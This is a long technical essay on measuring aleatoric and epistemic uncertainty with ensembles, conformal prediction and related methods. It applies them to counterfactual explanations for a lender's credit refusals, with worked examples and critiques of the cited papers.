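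Longer training can make an ensemble's estimate of EU worse. Suppose borrowers who match B repay either 10% or 90% of the time, both rates are equally likely, and nothing in the lender's records indicates which is right. The correct EU is then H(0.5) − H(0.1), or 0.531 bits. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, trained ensembles of eight small networks on a simulated problem with this structure. The best single prediction is 50%, and every network approached it as training continued. As the networks came to agree, the ensemble's estimate of EU fell from 0.333 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty properly, some networks would have predicted 10% and others 90%.

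This result applies most directly to networks that learn from many simulated data sets. A lender usually trains its ensemble on one set of real records, which is closer to another case that Young analyses, a linear model with more weights than records. There, the variance of the members' predictions for an input x is

α²‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that no combination of training records can reproduce, and α is the scale of the random starting weights. Training never adjusts the weights in that direction, so the members differ there only because they started differently. If the plausible true weights have a scale of τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖², and the ensemble's estimate is off by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling the starting scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty without any change in the data. But the factor is the same for every input, so in this case the ensemble would still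 rank two counterfactuals correctly. Only a fixed threshold for acceptable EU would be meaningless.

Practical ensembles fall between Young's two cases, and better methods exist. According to earlier work that Young cites, ensemble members behave like proper samples of the plausible models if their starting weights come from the right prior distribution and training keeps them anchored to it. Sokol and colleagues' results with DARE show that a different training method can also give EU a real influence on the search.

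### Confidence far from the data

Neural networks can give an applicant with an income of £500,000 an uncertainty estimate as low as the five linear models described earlier do. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. As income rises and the other features stay fixed, each unit switches on or off at certain incomes. The network's score follows a straight line between these switches and at all incomes beyond the last one.

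Suppose the last switch is at £100,000, where the score is 2 and the predicted probability is 88%. If the score then rises by 0.05 for every extra £1,000, it reaches 22 at £500,000. The probability there differs from 1 by less than one in a billion, even if nobody in the training data earned more than £100,000.

Far from the data, every member of the ensemble becomes nearly certain, so AU is close to 0 however noisy the real outcomes are. EU depends on whether the members' lines slope the same way. If all five slope upwards, EU is also close to 0. If three slope upwards and two downwards, EU approaches 0.971 bits. The lender therefore gets a warning only if its ensemble happens to contain both upward and downward lines.

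Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, demonstrated the problem using a network trained on handwritten digits. When they gave it pictures of clothing, it often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. They warn that some common remedies also have weaknesses. Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, and Monte Carlo dropout requires a network with dropout layers. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant to correct the overall level of confidence, doesn't reliably capture the EU from a shift in the data. In the income example, halving the score of 22 still leaves a probability of 99.998%.

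They also recommend checking the trust score, which is calculated from the training data. It is the distance from the input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. A score of 1 means both classes are equally close, and a higher score supports the prediction. The clothing pictures had significantly lower trust scores than ordinary digits. An outlier detector that ignores class labels gave similar results. The inputs it classed as outliers had an average trust score of 0.97, compared with 1.32 for the rest.

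Delaney and colleagues then applied the check to counterfactuals for digits that the network had misclassified. For a 5 classified as a 3, the prototype method produced a picture with an average probability of 0.56 and a trust score of 1.00. Retrieving the nearest real example from the counterfactual class gave 0.99 and 1.18. A method modelled on Wachter and colleagues' search produced pictures that were often hard to tell apart from the misclassified originals and had almost the same trust scores.

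Like the IM1 score, a trust score is a ratio, so it can look acceptable even for a point far from all the data. Suppose income is the only feature, the nearest borrower who repaid earned £100,000, and the nearest who defaulted earned £60,000. An applicant who earns £500,000 has a trust score of 440/400, or 1.1. A lender should therefore also check the distance itself to the nearest record.

Sokol and colleagues object that trust scores are one of several improvised substitutes for uncertainty, which can be unreliable when they don't fit the model being explained. For this check, however, some independence from the model is useful. A trust score uses only the network's predicted class, so the network's overconfidence doesn't affect it. The score does depend on the distance measure, which causes difficulties with skewed or categorical features.

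### The choice of model class

Whether a point counts as uncertain also depends on the type of model the lender allows. Sokol and colleagues illustrate this with a point in an empty region of a data set with two features. A linear classifier predicts the point's class with fairly low uncertainty, but a quadratic classifier, whose boundary can curve, can't determine the class without more data.

An invented example with one feature shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that all past borrowers earned between £20,000 and £60,000. Write x for income in thousands of pounds, and let five models have the score

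0.2(x − 45) + c(x − 45)²

with c equal to −0.004, −0.002, 0, 0.002 and 0.004. Their predicted probabilities differ by less than 10 percentage points at any income in the data, so the lender may find them hard to tell apart. At £200,000, two of them give a probability close to 0 and three give one close to 1. A lender that allows only linear models keeps c = 0 and finds almost no uncertainty. If it allows all five, it finds a TU of 0.971 bits, all of it epistemic.

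The linear model is probably right here, because few lenders would expect people on £200,000 to default more often than people on £60,000. The lender could use this knowledge to require that the predicted probability rise with income, which would rule out the two models that curve downwards. A more flexible model therefore doesn't always give a better estimate. For counterfactual B, the lender may have no comparable knowledge. A low EU from a restrictive model would then reflect an untested assumption.

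A decision tree instead divides the feature space into boxes and gives one prediction for each. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so an applicant with £500,000 gets the same prediction as the richest borrowers in the training data. Sokol and colleagues remark that closing the boxes on all sides could drastically change both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates.

As a check, the lender can train several types of model that predict about equally well and compare them at the counterfactual. If they all have low EU there but predict different classes, the low values come from the assumptions built into each type. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all of the types may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuitable choice of model class is hard to detect.

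### Complete ignorance reads as noise

Even a perfect representation of what the lender knows can produce a misleading split. Suppose that the lender knows nothing about borrowers who match a counterfactual, so that every repayment rate p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The average is 0.5, which makes TU 1 bit. AU is the average of H(p) over all values of p:

AU = ∫₀¹ H(p) dp = −2 ∫₀¹ p log₂ p dp = 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits

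The factor of 2 appears because the two terms of H(p) have the same integral, and the last step follows because −p ln p integrates to 1/4 between 0 and 1. This leaves only 0.279 bits for EU. Similarly, an ensemble of five members at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has an AU of 0.740 bits and an EU of 0.260 bits.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that when a learner has no data yet, all of its uncertainty should count as epistemic. A lender that trusted the figures would conclude that outcomes for such borrowers are mostly random. It might then look for a new feature, when the problem is that it has no records of similar people.

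The formula gives this result because EU measures how much a single outcome would reveal about p. A lender that starts from complete ignorance and sees one borrower repay raises its average estimate only from 1/2 to 2/3. If the only possible rates were 0 and 1, one outcome would reveal the rate, and EU would be 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues therefore describe EU as a measure of conflict between hypotheses rather than of ignorance. For two classes, a lender should compare EU with 0.279 bits, the value that complete ignorance produces, as well as with the maximum of 1 bit.

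Their wider critique starts from a list of properties that good measures should have:

- None of the three measures is ever negative.
- EU is zero if the learner is sure of the probability.
- EU and TU are largest under complete ignorance.
- EU and TU rise if the learner's belief about the probability spreads out around the same average.
- AU and TU rise if the belief moves closer to even odds.
- EU stays the same if the belief moves without changing shape.

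The calculation above shows that EU is not largest under complete ignorance. EU also changes when the belief shifts, even if its width stays the same. A uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 has an EU of 0.039 bits, while one between 0.45 and 0.85 has an EU of 0.043. (The paper gives 0.08 for the second, which doesn't match the formula.) A difference of 0.004 bits would rarely matter to a lender. TU depends only on the average of the belief, so the spread doesn't affect it.

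EU seems to meet the requirement about spreading out, although Wimmer and colleagues state that it fails this one too. When predictions spread out around the same average, the average of H falls because its curve bends downward, so EU rises. Their example instead compares two beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5.

They also question whether aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) should add up to total uncertainty (TU). Suppose TU and EU both start at their maximum of 1 bit when the lender has no data. AU, the difference between them, must then start at 0, even if the outcomes are very noisy. On this view, TU minus EU is at best a lower bound on the real noise.

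One can defend the standard split by treating AU as a forecast. If repayment rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across many kinds of borrowers, the noise would average 0.721 bits, and unlimited data would remove 0.279 bits on average. But the forecast can be far off for a particular kind of borrower. If their true repayment rate is 2%, the noise is 0.141 bits, and data will eventually remove the other 0.859 bits.

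*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes this argument in general terms. It treats the standard AU as an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the standard EU as an estimate of the uncertainty that would disappear. In simulations with a known true process, these estimates were poor when there were few records and improved as the number rose towards 1,000. Choosing new data by EU still led to better predictions than choosing it by TU, even in settings where TU was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. The paper suggests that this is because EU tracks how much the next record will reveal about the model's parameters. A lender could therefore use EU to decide where to collect records first, without expecting uncertainty to fall by the amount EU estimates.

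Other measures remove some of the problems. Variance, which Sale and colleagues favour, gives the same epistemic uncertainty to two beliefs that have the same shape but different positions. Under complete ignorance, however, it splits a total of 0.25 into 0.167 aleatoric and 0.083 epistemic, so it still counts two thirds of the uncertainty as noise.

A more radical option is to stop averaging. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) compares Bayesian inference with credal inference, which represents ignorance by a set of possible probability distributions. For the five members from 0.1 to 0.9, the lender could report that the noise lies between 0.469 and 1 bit. Under complete ignorance, the range would run from 0 to 1. Reporting a range makes it clear that the lender doesn't know how noisy the outcomes are. But a range is harder to minimise in a search than a single number, and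 one unusual member can widen it considerably. Wimmer and colleagues also caution that such methods don't necessarily make it simpler to split the total uncertainty.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

If AU measured only noise, it would stay roughly constant as the training data grew. Wimmer and colleagues tested this on digits and small colour photographs, training on 1% to 100% of the available pictures. AU started high and fell in three of their four experiments, so it partly measured a shortage of data. EU was fairly low even when there were very few pictures and the predictions were poor.

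In one experiment, classifiers trained to tell upright rectangles from wide ones were shown irregular polygons. With an ensemble of networks, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose. With the Laplace approximation, which takes one trained network and draws variations on its weights from a normal distribution, almost all of the increase was in epistemic uncertainty. A lender that switched between these methods could get a different diagnosis for the same counterfactual.

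In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the split on a much larger scale, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the rank correlation between AU and EU, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order. It was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that represent a range of plausible predictions, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on a smaller collection. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

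The shape of the probability curve may explain part of the rest, as the five linear models show. They place the boundary between £43,000 and £47,000, a £4,000 spread that is the same for every applicant. At an income of £45,000, their predicted probabilities differ by up to 20 percentage points, and EU is 0.014 bits. At £60,000, where the curve is flatter, they differ by less than 4 points, and EU is 0.003 bits. AU also falls, from 0.986 to 0.280 bits. Both estimates fall because the applicant is further from the boundary, even though the models still disagree just as much about where it is.

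Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that two separate estimators may work better than a single formula. They measured EU with the Mahalanobis method, which calculates how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal features, and AU by the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis method was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption stronger. The entropy was far from a perfect measure of noise, since nearly every method's correlation with how much human labellers disagreed about an image was between 0.37 and 0.46.

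These experiments used images and models trained on large data sets, so the correlations may differ for a lender's tabular data. The lender can calculate the rank correlation between AU and EU across its own counterfactuals. If it is close to 1, the counterfactuals have nearly the same order under both, and separate thresholds will add little to a threshold for TU. A low correlation doesn't prove that the split is right, since two poor estimates can also be uncorrelated.

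### What the lender could still find out

Whether uncertainty counts as AU or EU also depends on what information the lender can collect. In the earlier example, recording the type of job would lower the AU of counterfactual A from 0.971 bits to an average of 0.675. That 0.296-bit reduction is part of the AU for a model without the feature, but a loan officer could treat it as EU because a call to the employer would reveal the type of job. For the same reason, it is debatable whether Christodoulou and Sun raised EU when they left out features.

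Hüllermeier and Waegeman follow the usual definition of EU as the reducible part of the uncertainty, and many methods also assume that more training data will reduce it. Young proves that this assumption can contradict the standard formula. Suppose either all pensioners repay or none do, with equal probability, and the lender has records only of salaried borrowers, whose outcomes reveal nothing about pensioners. There is then one bit of uncertainty about whether a pensioner will repay, and the formula correctly classes all of it as epistemic. The outcome of a single loan to a pensioner would remove this uncertainty, but a million more loans to salaried borrowers would not reduce it.

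Young therefore divides EU into ignorance that more of the same data would remove and ignorance that requires data from elsewhere. Collecting the right data can reduce EU with far fewer records. Suppose that pensioners repay either 10% or 90% of the time, so that EU is 0.531 bits. Young's formulas imply that ten loans to pensioners would bring it below 0.01 bits on average. If pensioners receive only one loan in 10,000, at least a quarter of the EU would remain after 7,800 ordinary loans. Extra data of the same kind can also raise EU a little. In one of Young's simulations, it rose by about a quarter as the number of records grew from 2 to 32.

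Young accepts that most practitioners, if asked, would say "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same, but points out that many systems respond to high EU by collecting more ordinary data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, likewise argue that popular definitions of the two kinds directly contradict each other, and they propose a spectrum of uncertainties instead. For a lender, the names matter less than what data it could obtain, such as more loans of the usual kind, loans to people it normally refuses, or answers to new questions. High EU at counterfactual B is a reason to collect data only if some of the data it could obtain would include people who match B.

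### Changes after training

All of these estimates describe conditions when the training data was collected. Suppose that thousands of past borrowers matched counterfactual A and 60% of them repaid, but interest rates then rise and the repayment rate drops to 40%. Every member of the ensemble still predicts 60%, so EU remains 0. AU remains 0.971 bits, which is still correct because H(0.4) equals H(0.6). Both uncertainties are right, but most people who follow the advice will now default.

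Sokol and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates assume a stable world. This assumption can fail, for example, when processes change over time, new classes appear or the features contain measurement errors. Epistemic uncertainty may help detect a change that brings in applicants with unfamiliar features, since the models may disagree about them, but it can't help if familiar applicants start to have different outcomes.

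Mucsányi and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs and checked whether wrong predictions still had higher uncertainty than correct ones. On ImageNet, nearly all methods separated wrong from correct predictions about as well as before, even when accuracy fell below 25%. On the smaller data set, the separation got worse as accuracy fell. Good results on one data set are therefore weak evidence for another. The tests also don't cover a change like the rise in interest rates, where the correct answer itself changes, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

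Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether to trust the model, and that users need to check it against outside data. A lender could train its ensemble only on loans made before some past date and compare the predictions with what happened to later borrowers. If 100 later borrowers match counterfactual A and the 60% estimate still holds, between about 50 and 70 of them should repay. If only 40 do, the world has probably changed, or the later borrowers differ in some way that the lender doesn't record. The lender can repeat the test for several past dates to see how far repayment rates have tended to drift between one model and the next, and allow for similar drift when setting a target for new applicants.

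## Deciding what to do with an uncertain counterfactual

Once the lender has measured AU and EU at a counterfactual and has some reason to trust the estimates, it still has to decide what to tell the applicant. It has five main options:

- offer the counterfactual and say how uncertain it is;
- search for another one, which will often ask more of her;
- collect more data first, either about borrowers in general or about her;
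- explain the refusal in a different way, for example by listing the features that counted most against her;
- decline to explain, or pass the case to a loan officer.

Following another counterfactual may take the applicant more effort, and collecting data costs the lender money and delays her answer. Declining to explain costs the lender very little, but it leaves her with a refusal she can neither act on nor contest, so it makes sense as a last resort.

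### Rejecting explanations when EU is high

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a rule for choosing between some of these options. If EU is high at the factual input, the lender withholds the usual explanation and tells the applicant that the model lacks training data for cases like hers. If EU is low, the choice depends on AU. An applicant with high AU gets a counterfactual, and one with low AU gets a feature-importance explanation, which scores each feature's contribution to the prediction.

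The reasoning is that an explanation describes the model, and people can learn little from a model about a region where it had no data. Low epistemic uncertainty with high aleatoric uncertainty suggests a well-populated region where the classes mix, so an example of the other class is probably close by. If both are low, the input probably lies well inside one class, where small changes to it should hardly affect which features matter.

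*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* gives a theoretical reason for the first step. Traditional rules for withholding a prediction consider only AU, whereas *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) develops a rule that considers only EU. It shows that the common entropy and variance measures of EU correspond to regret, the extra loss that comes from not knowing the true probabilities. In the five-model ensemble, suppose that member i is right and the lender predicts the average p̄. With logarithmic loss, the regret is

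pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/p̄) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄))

Averaging this regret over the members gives exactly EU, so the average regret is zero for counterfactual A and 0.878 bits for counterfactual B. With squared error, the regret is (pᵢ − p̄)², and its average is the variance of the members' predictions. A rule based on AU would reject A and keep B, while a rule based on EU would do the opposite. The EU rule suits a lender that can still collect data.

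The evidence that rejection improves explanations is weaker. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations each EU threshold would reject and show the most uncertain test case from each of two data sets. One is a glass sample that is an outlier. The other is a digit image whose counterfactual makes no sense, and they trained the digit classifier on only 2,000 images. These extreme cases don't show how good the explanations near a threshold are, and Zhu and colleagues don't recommend a threshold.

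In another experiment, they tested rejection more systematically by measuring whether feature-importance explanations become less stable as AU rises, before and after removing the 30% of cases with the highest EU. When they estimated uncertainty from each case's nearest neighbours, removing those cases strengthened the relationship on eight of ten data sets and weakened it on none. When they used a random forest, which is an ensemble, removing the cases strengthened the relationship on four data sets and weakened it on five. A lender that uses an ensemble therefore has less support for the rule.

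The rule also checks EU in only one place, the applicant's own record. The applicant on £30,000 is an ordinary borrower, so her record would pass. But EU is high at counterfactual B, where the advice would take her, so the lender should apply the rejection step there as well.

Declining to explain could also burden some groups more than others, since epistemic uncertainty tends to be high for people who resemble few past borrowers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a similar problem for predictions under UK law, using consumer credit as one case study. It compares selective abstention, where the system withholds an uncertain prediction, with selective friction, where staff see the prediction with a warning. It argues that friction is legally preferable because it better supports meaningful human judgement, but it leaves open whether friction leads to better decisions. Friction seems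 sensible for explanations too, because it lets a loan officer see counterfactual B alongside the five conflicting predictions and ask the applicant questions.

### High AU at the start and low AU at the end

Zhu and colleagues find that counterfactuals are more stable when AU is high at the factual input. This doesn't contradict the earlier advice to look for counterfactuals with low AU, because that advice concerns AU at the counterfactual.

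In the simple income model, an applicant who earns £44,000 has a predicted probability of repaying of 45% and an AU of 0.99 bits, and she needs only £1,000 more to reach the boundary. The applicant who earns £30,000 has an AU of 0.28 bits and needs £15,000 more. High AU at the start therefore goes with a smaller change, but it doesn't lead to a better outcome, since both applicants would arrive at £45,000 with a 50% chance of repaying. If they aimed for an 80% chance instead, both would need to earn about £52,000. The first applicant would still need the smaller increase, and both would end up with lower AU than at the boundary.

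"Stability" in this experiment also differs from validity. Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training example whose label differs from the predicted class as the counterfactual, and they measure stability by how close it is, without retraining the model. The counterfactual may not even be valid for the current model, because its label is the recorded outcome and the model may have predicted the opposite. For example, the nearest borrower who repaid might have earned £44,200, and the lender's model would refuse that person too. This is most likely where outcomes are mixed, which is where the rule recommends counterfactuals.

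The strength of the result depends on how aleatoric uncertainty (AU) was estimated. The table gives the rank correlation between AU and the distance to the counterfactual on ten small tabular data sets. A negative correlation means that counterfactuals tend to be closer where AU is higher.

| Estimate of AU | Strongest negative correlation | Weakest or most contrary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the nearest neighbours | −0.89 | −0.45 |
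| Distances to the centre of each class | −0.73 | −0.04 |
| Random forest ensemble | −0.69 | +0.30 |

For the ensemble, the correlation was positive on two data sets and no stronger than −0.13 on four others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that local estimates work better. However, the nearest-neighbour estimate has a built-in advantage because it calculates aleatoric uncertainty from the labels of the seven closest training examples. If those labels conflict, at least one of the seven has a label other than the predicted class. The nearest such example is the counterfactual, so high aleatoric uncertainty almost guarantees a short distance.

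Under the rule, the applicant on £30,000 would get a feature-importance explanation because the AU at her current record is low. The explanation could show that her income counted most against her, but not how much more she needs to earn. That may be enough if she wants to understand the refusal, but if she wants the loan, her low AU is a poor reason not to give her a target income.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu describe two further kinds of explanation, semifactuals and alterfactuals. A semifactual is a change that would not alter the decision. For example, if the applicant's income rose to £40,000, the simple income model would still give only a 27% chance of repayment. Knowing this could spare the applicant wasted effort. Semifactuals can also guide data collection, since they include features like the past illness mentioned earlier, which matters only once the lender learns of a missed payment.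 An alterfactual identifies features that play no part in the decision. The paper also derives validity guarantees for advice based on partial information. These can indicate whether an applicant can act on the advice now or should supply more details first.

### Conditions on the mean and the variance

To apply any of these rules, the lender has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Duell and Fan require an average probability of at least 1 − δ for the desired class and a variance of at most ε, both calculated over the posterior, the distribution over plausible models after training. Their experiments use δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. These conditions come with guarantees.

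Cantelli's inequality shows what such conditions achieve in the simplest case, where the lender's next model is another draw from the same posterior. It limits how often a quantity with mean μ and variance σ² can fall at least k below its mean:

P(p ≤ μ − k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

If a counterfactual has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, a model's prediction has to fall 0.4 below the mean to reach 0.5. At most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.16), or 5.9%, of models drawn from the posterior would therefore give the desired class a probability of 0.5 or less. With the same mean but no limit on the variance, a fifth of the models could give 0.5 while the rest give 1.

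For counterfactual A the variance is zero, so no model in the posterior would reject it. For B the 96% limit is correct but too loose to be useful, since only two of the five members reject it. These figures apply only if the next model behaves like a draw from the posterior that supplied the mean and variance. If the lender changes the architecture or the economy changes, the 5.9% no longer holds.

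Duell and Fan's theorems deal with a posterior that moves when new data arrive. They measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the new posterior from the old one, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they separate. For a counterfactual that meets both conditions before the update, the theorems state that

new mean ≥ (1 − δ) − 2√(D/2)

new variance ≤ ε + 6√(D/2)

The first proof uses the fact that every prediction lies between 0 and 1, which means the average can change by at most the amount of probability the update moves from some models to others. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that amount to √(D/2), so the factor of 2 in the first theorem is unnecessary. To keep a counterfactual with a mean of 0.95 at or above 0.5, the theorem as stated requires D to be at most 0.10125. Without the factor, D could be as high as 0.405.

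The second theorem is much weaker. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so with ε = 0.01 the theorem adds nothing when D is above 0.0032.

Even a D of 0.1 is a very small update for a neural network, because the divergence adds up over all the weights. Suppose a network has 4,000 weights, roughly the number Duell and Fan used on tabular data, with independent normal distributions. Shifting the mean of each weight by 0.7% of its standard deviation already gives a D of 4,000 × 0.007²/2, or about 0.1.

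Their test of the first theorem used updates even smaller than this. They trained a network on 95% of a breast cancer data set, then added 1% of the data at a time, updating only the final layer at a very low learning rate. Over five updates, D stayed below 0.0005. The theorem guaranteed a mean of at least 0.968 each time, and the actual mean never fell below 0.997. But almost any confident counterfactual would have survived these updates. Retraining from a new random seed can move the weights much further, and in one of the tests described earlier it overturned about half of the nearest counterfactuals.

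The lender also can't calculate D until it has the new model, and by then it can run the counterfactual through that model and get an exact answer. The theorem may be more useful as the basis for a promise. A lender could commit to keeping D below a fixed limit for as long as its advice stands, or to contacting the people it has advised when an update pushes D above the limit. Duell and Fan leave continual updating and drifting data to future work.

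They also compared their search, which combines the two conditions with terms for plausibility and distance, with four other methods on five data sets. On all five, its counterfactuals were on average the closest to training examples of the desired class. We can't learn much about the guarantees from this comparison, because it included counterfactuals that didn't meet the conditions. On the breast cancer data with Bayesian networks, only 86.8% of the search's counterfactuals got the desired class, compared with 99.4% for Wachter and colleagues' method. The comparison's "robustness ratio" measures how far a counterfactual moves when the factual input changes slightly. The model stays the same, so the ratio doesn't measure validity after retraining.

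### How conformal prediction works

Duell and Fan's conditions rely on the model's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Conformal prediction checks those probabilities against the outcomes of people the lender left out of the training data. It gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

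*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to search for counterfactuals. It first gives every held-out borrower a score for how badly the model's prediction fits what happened. For neural networks, it divides the highest probability the model gave to any other outcome by the probability it gave to the actual one, then takes the logarithm of the result. With the simple income model, someone on £50,000 scores −1 if she repaid and +1 if she defaulted.

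Suppose the lender has 99 held-out borrowers and accepts a 10% error rate. It takes the 90th smallest of their scores, say 2.2, as the threshold. For a new borrower, it works out each outcome's score and keeps the outcomes that score 2.2 or less. At £50,000, both outcomes qualify, so the prediction set is "repay or default". At £60,000, default would score 3, so the set contains only "repay".

The 90% figure comes from a ranking argument. If the new borrower comes from the same population as the 99 held-out borrowers, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The argument doesn't require an accurate model, only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new borrower and the held-out ones wouldn't change the probabilities.

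### Why a search breaks the guarantee

The simplest version of CONFEX looks for the nearest record whose prediction set contains only the desired class. With two classes and one threshold for everyone, this means requiring a higher predicted probability. In the example, the applicant would need just over £56,000, where the model gives the desired class a probability of 90%.

The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to her, because the search chose the counterfactual for being close to the factual input and having a confident prediction, rather than drawing a borrower at random. The guarantee is also only an average. The sets could be right for just 33% of an unusual 5% of the population and 93% of everyone else, and still be right for 90% overall. A search could place every applicant's counterfactual in that unusual 5%.

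Ideally, the guarantee would hold at every possible record, but unless the features are discrete, no method can achieve this exactly from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore aim for local coverage, where the guarantee holds within small neighbourhoods. Their main method, CONFEX-Tree, divides the held-out records into boxes until no box is wider than a chosen bandwidth, and calculates a separate threshold for each box. If a candidate lies more than half a bandwidth from the centre of its box on any feature, the method includes every outcome in the candidate's prediction set, so the search can't select it. For example, if no held-out borrower earned close to £500,000, an applicant with that income would fail this check however confident the model is.

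To find the nearest record that passes, they use mixed-integer linear programming, which here minimises distance under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form because it is piecewise linear, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can record whether each unit is on. Decision trees and the boxes fit it too. The solver either finds the closest qualifying record or proves that none exists, while a gradient-based search can miss a record that qualifies. The method needs a lot of computing time, which makes it hard to use with very large models.

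### What CONFEX achieved

Nobody knows the true outcome of an invented record, so Bilkhoo and colleagues tested coverage with real records. For each case, they found the closest test record whose prediction set contained only the desired class, and checked whether its actual label matched. The table shows how often the labels matched for neural networks with a coverage target of 90%. The bandwidth is a multiple of the typical distance between two records.

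| Method | California Housing | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 71.1% | 56.3% |
| Tree, bandwidth 0.05 | 100% | No qualifying test record |
| Tree, bandwidth 0.1 | 93.9% | 100% |
| Tree, bandwidth 0.2 | 69.3% | 97.5% |
| Tree, bandwidth 0.3 | 75.1% | 38.5% |

The single threshold missed the target badly on both data sets, which confirms that the search breaks the guarantee. Small boxes fixed this, but the right size differs between data sets, and a slightly larger bandwidth can undo the benefit. On German Credit, the method was well above the target at a bandwidth of 0.2 but did worse at 0.3 than with no boxes. A lender would have to run this test on its own data before relying on any bandwidth.

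Small boxes also made the counterfactuals more plausible. On California Housing, an outlier detector classed 86% of them as ordinary records, compared with 68% for the single threshold. On German Credit, it classed 100% as ordinary, compared with about 62%. Bilkhoo and colleagues report these figures for a bandwidth of 0.05 because it gave the best plausibility. No German Credit test record qualified at that bandwidth, so the coverage there is unknown. On California Housing, the changes were also seven times as large as with the single threshold.

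Under some strict settings, the method found no counterfactual for anyone, which the ranking argument helps to explain. A box needs at least nine held-out records to have a finite threshold at an error rate of 10%, and at least 99 at 1%. German Credit has only about 200 held-out records in total.

The guarantee is that, among ordinary people in a box, the prediction set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. Fewer than 90% of those whose set contains only "repay" may actually repay. Suppose a box covers 100 people, of whom 50 get the set "repay or default", which can't be wrong, and the other 50 get only "repay". All ten permitted errors could fall on the second group, in which case 20% of them would default. The guarantee also applies to people who already had these features, and it doesn't cover the decisions made with the lender's next model. Still, it concerns real outcomes,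 unlike Duell and Fan's conditions.

### Finding out which uncertainty is to blame

A prediction set with both outcomes doesn't show whether AU or EU is responsible. CONFEX-Tree would probably reject both A and B because each has the set "repay or default". A gets this set because its box contains many borrowers with mixed outcomes, and B gets it because its box contains too few borrowers for a finite threshold. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) interprets its conformal scores as summaries of total uncertainty, which combine the variability of the outcomes with errors in the model and the limited number of held-out records. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) notes that practitioners usually apply conformal prediction to classifiers that can express AU but not EU, and develops a version for sets of probability distributions,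 which can express both.

A simple first check is to count the held-out records in the box. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, offer a more precise one. The lender pretends that a borrower matching the counterfactual has repaid, adds this imaginary record to the data, and sees how far the predicted probability rises. They call the rise formability. If w is the average probability before the update and Φ is the rise, then for an exact Bayesian update

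variance across models = w × Φ

For counterfactual B, one imaginary repayment would raise the average from 60% to 98%. Multiplying this rise of 0.38 by 0.6 gives 0.228, the same variance as before. For A, the average would stay at 60%, so its variance is zero.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested this in a simulation in which two groups of data points moved closer together. At the point midway between them, EU fell and AU rose, but a single model gave a probability of 50% throughout. The entropy of its prediction therefore stayed the same, while the estimate based on formability changed. For deep networks, the exact update takes too much computation, so the lender would need an approximation.

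### A procedure for counterfactuals A and B

The lender could combine these checks as follows:

1. Confirm that the current model accepts the counterfactual, that the applicant could make the change, and that the change could plausibly improve repayment itself.
2. Compare EU at her own record and around the counterfactual with its usual level among accepted borrowers. If it is unusually high, search where there are more data.
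3. If EU is acceptable, compare the average probability with the repayment rate the lender needs. If it falls short, look for a larger change, or for a new feature that separates the people who repay from those who default.
4. If no counterfactual passes at a cost the applicant can bear, give her another kind of explanation and refer her to a loan officer.
5. Tell her how long the advice will stand, and record what happens to the people who follow it.

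Counterfactual A, the income of £47,000, passes the second step because all five models agree. The third step depends on the repayment rate the lender requires. If 60% is enough, the lender can offer A. If it needs 80%, the estimated income from the simple income model is about £52,000, and the lender should check EU at that income before recommending it.

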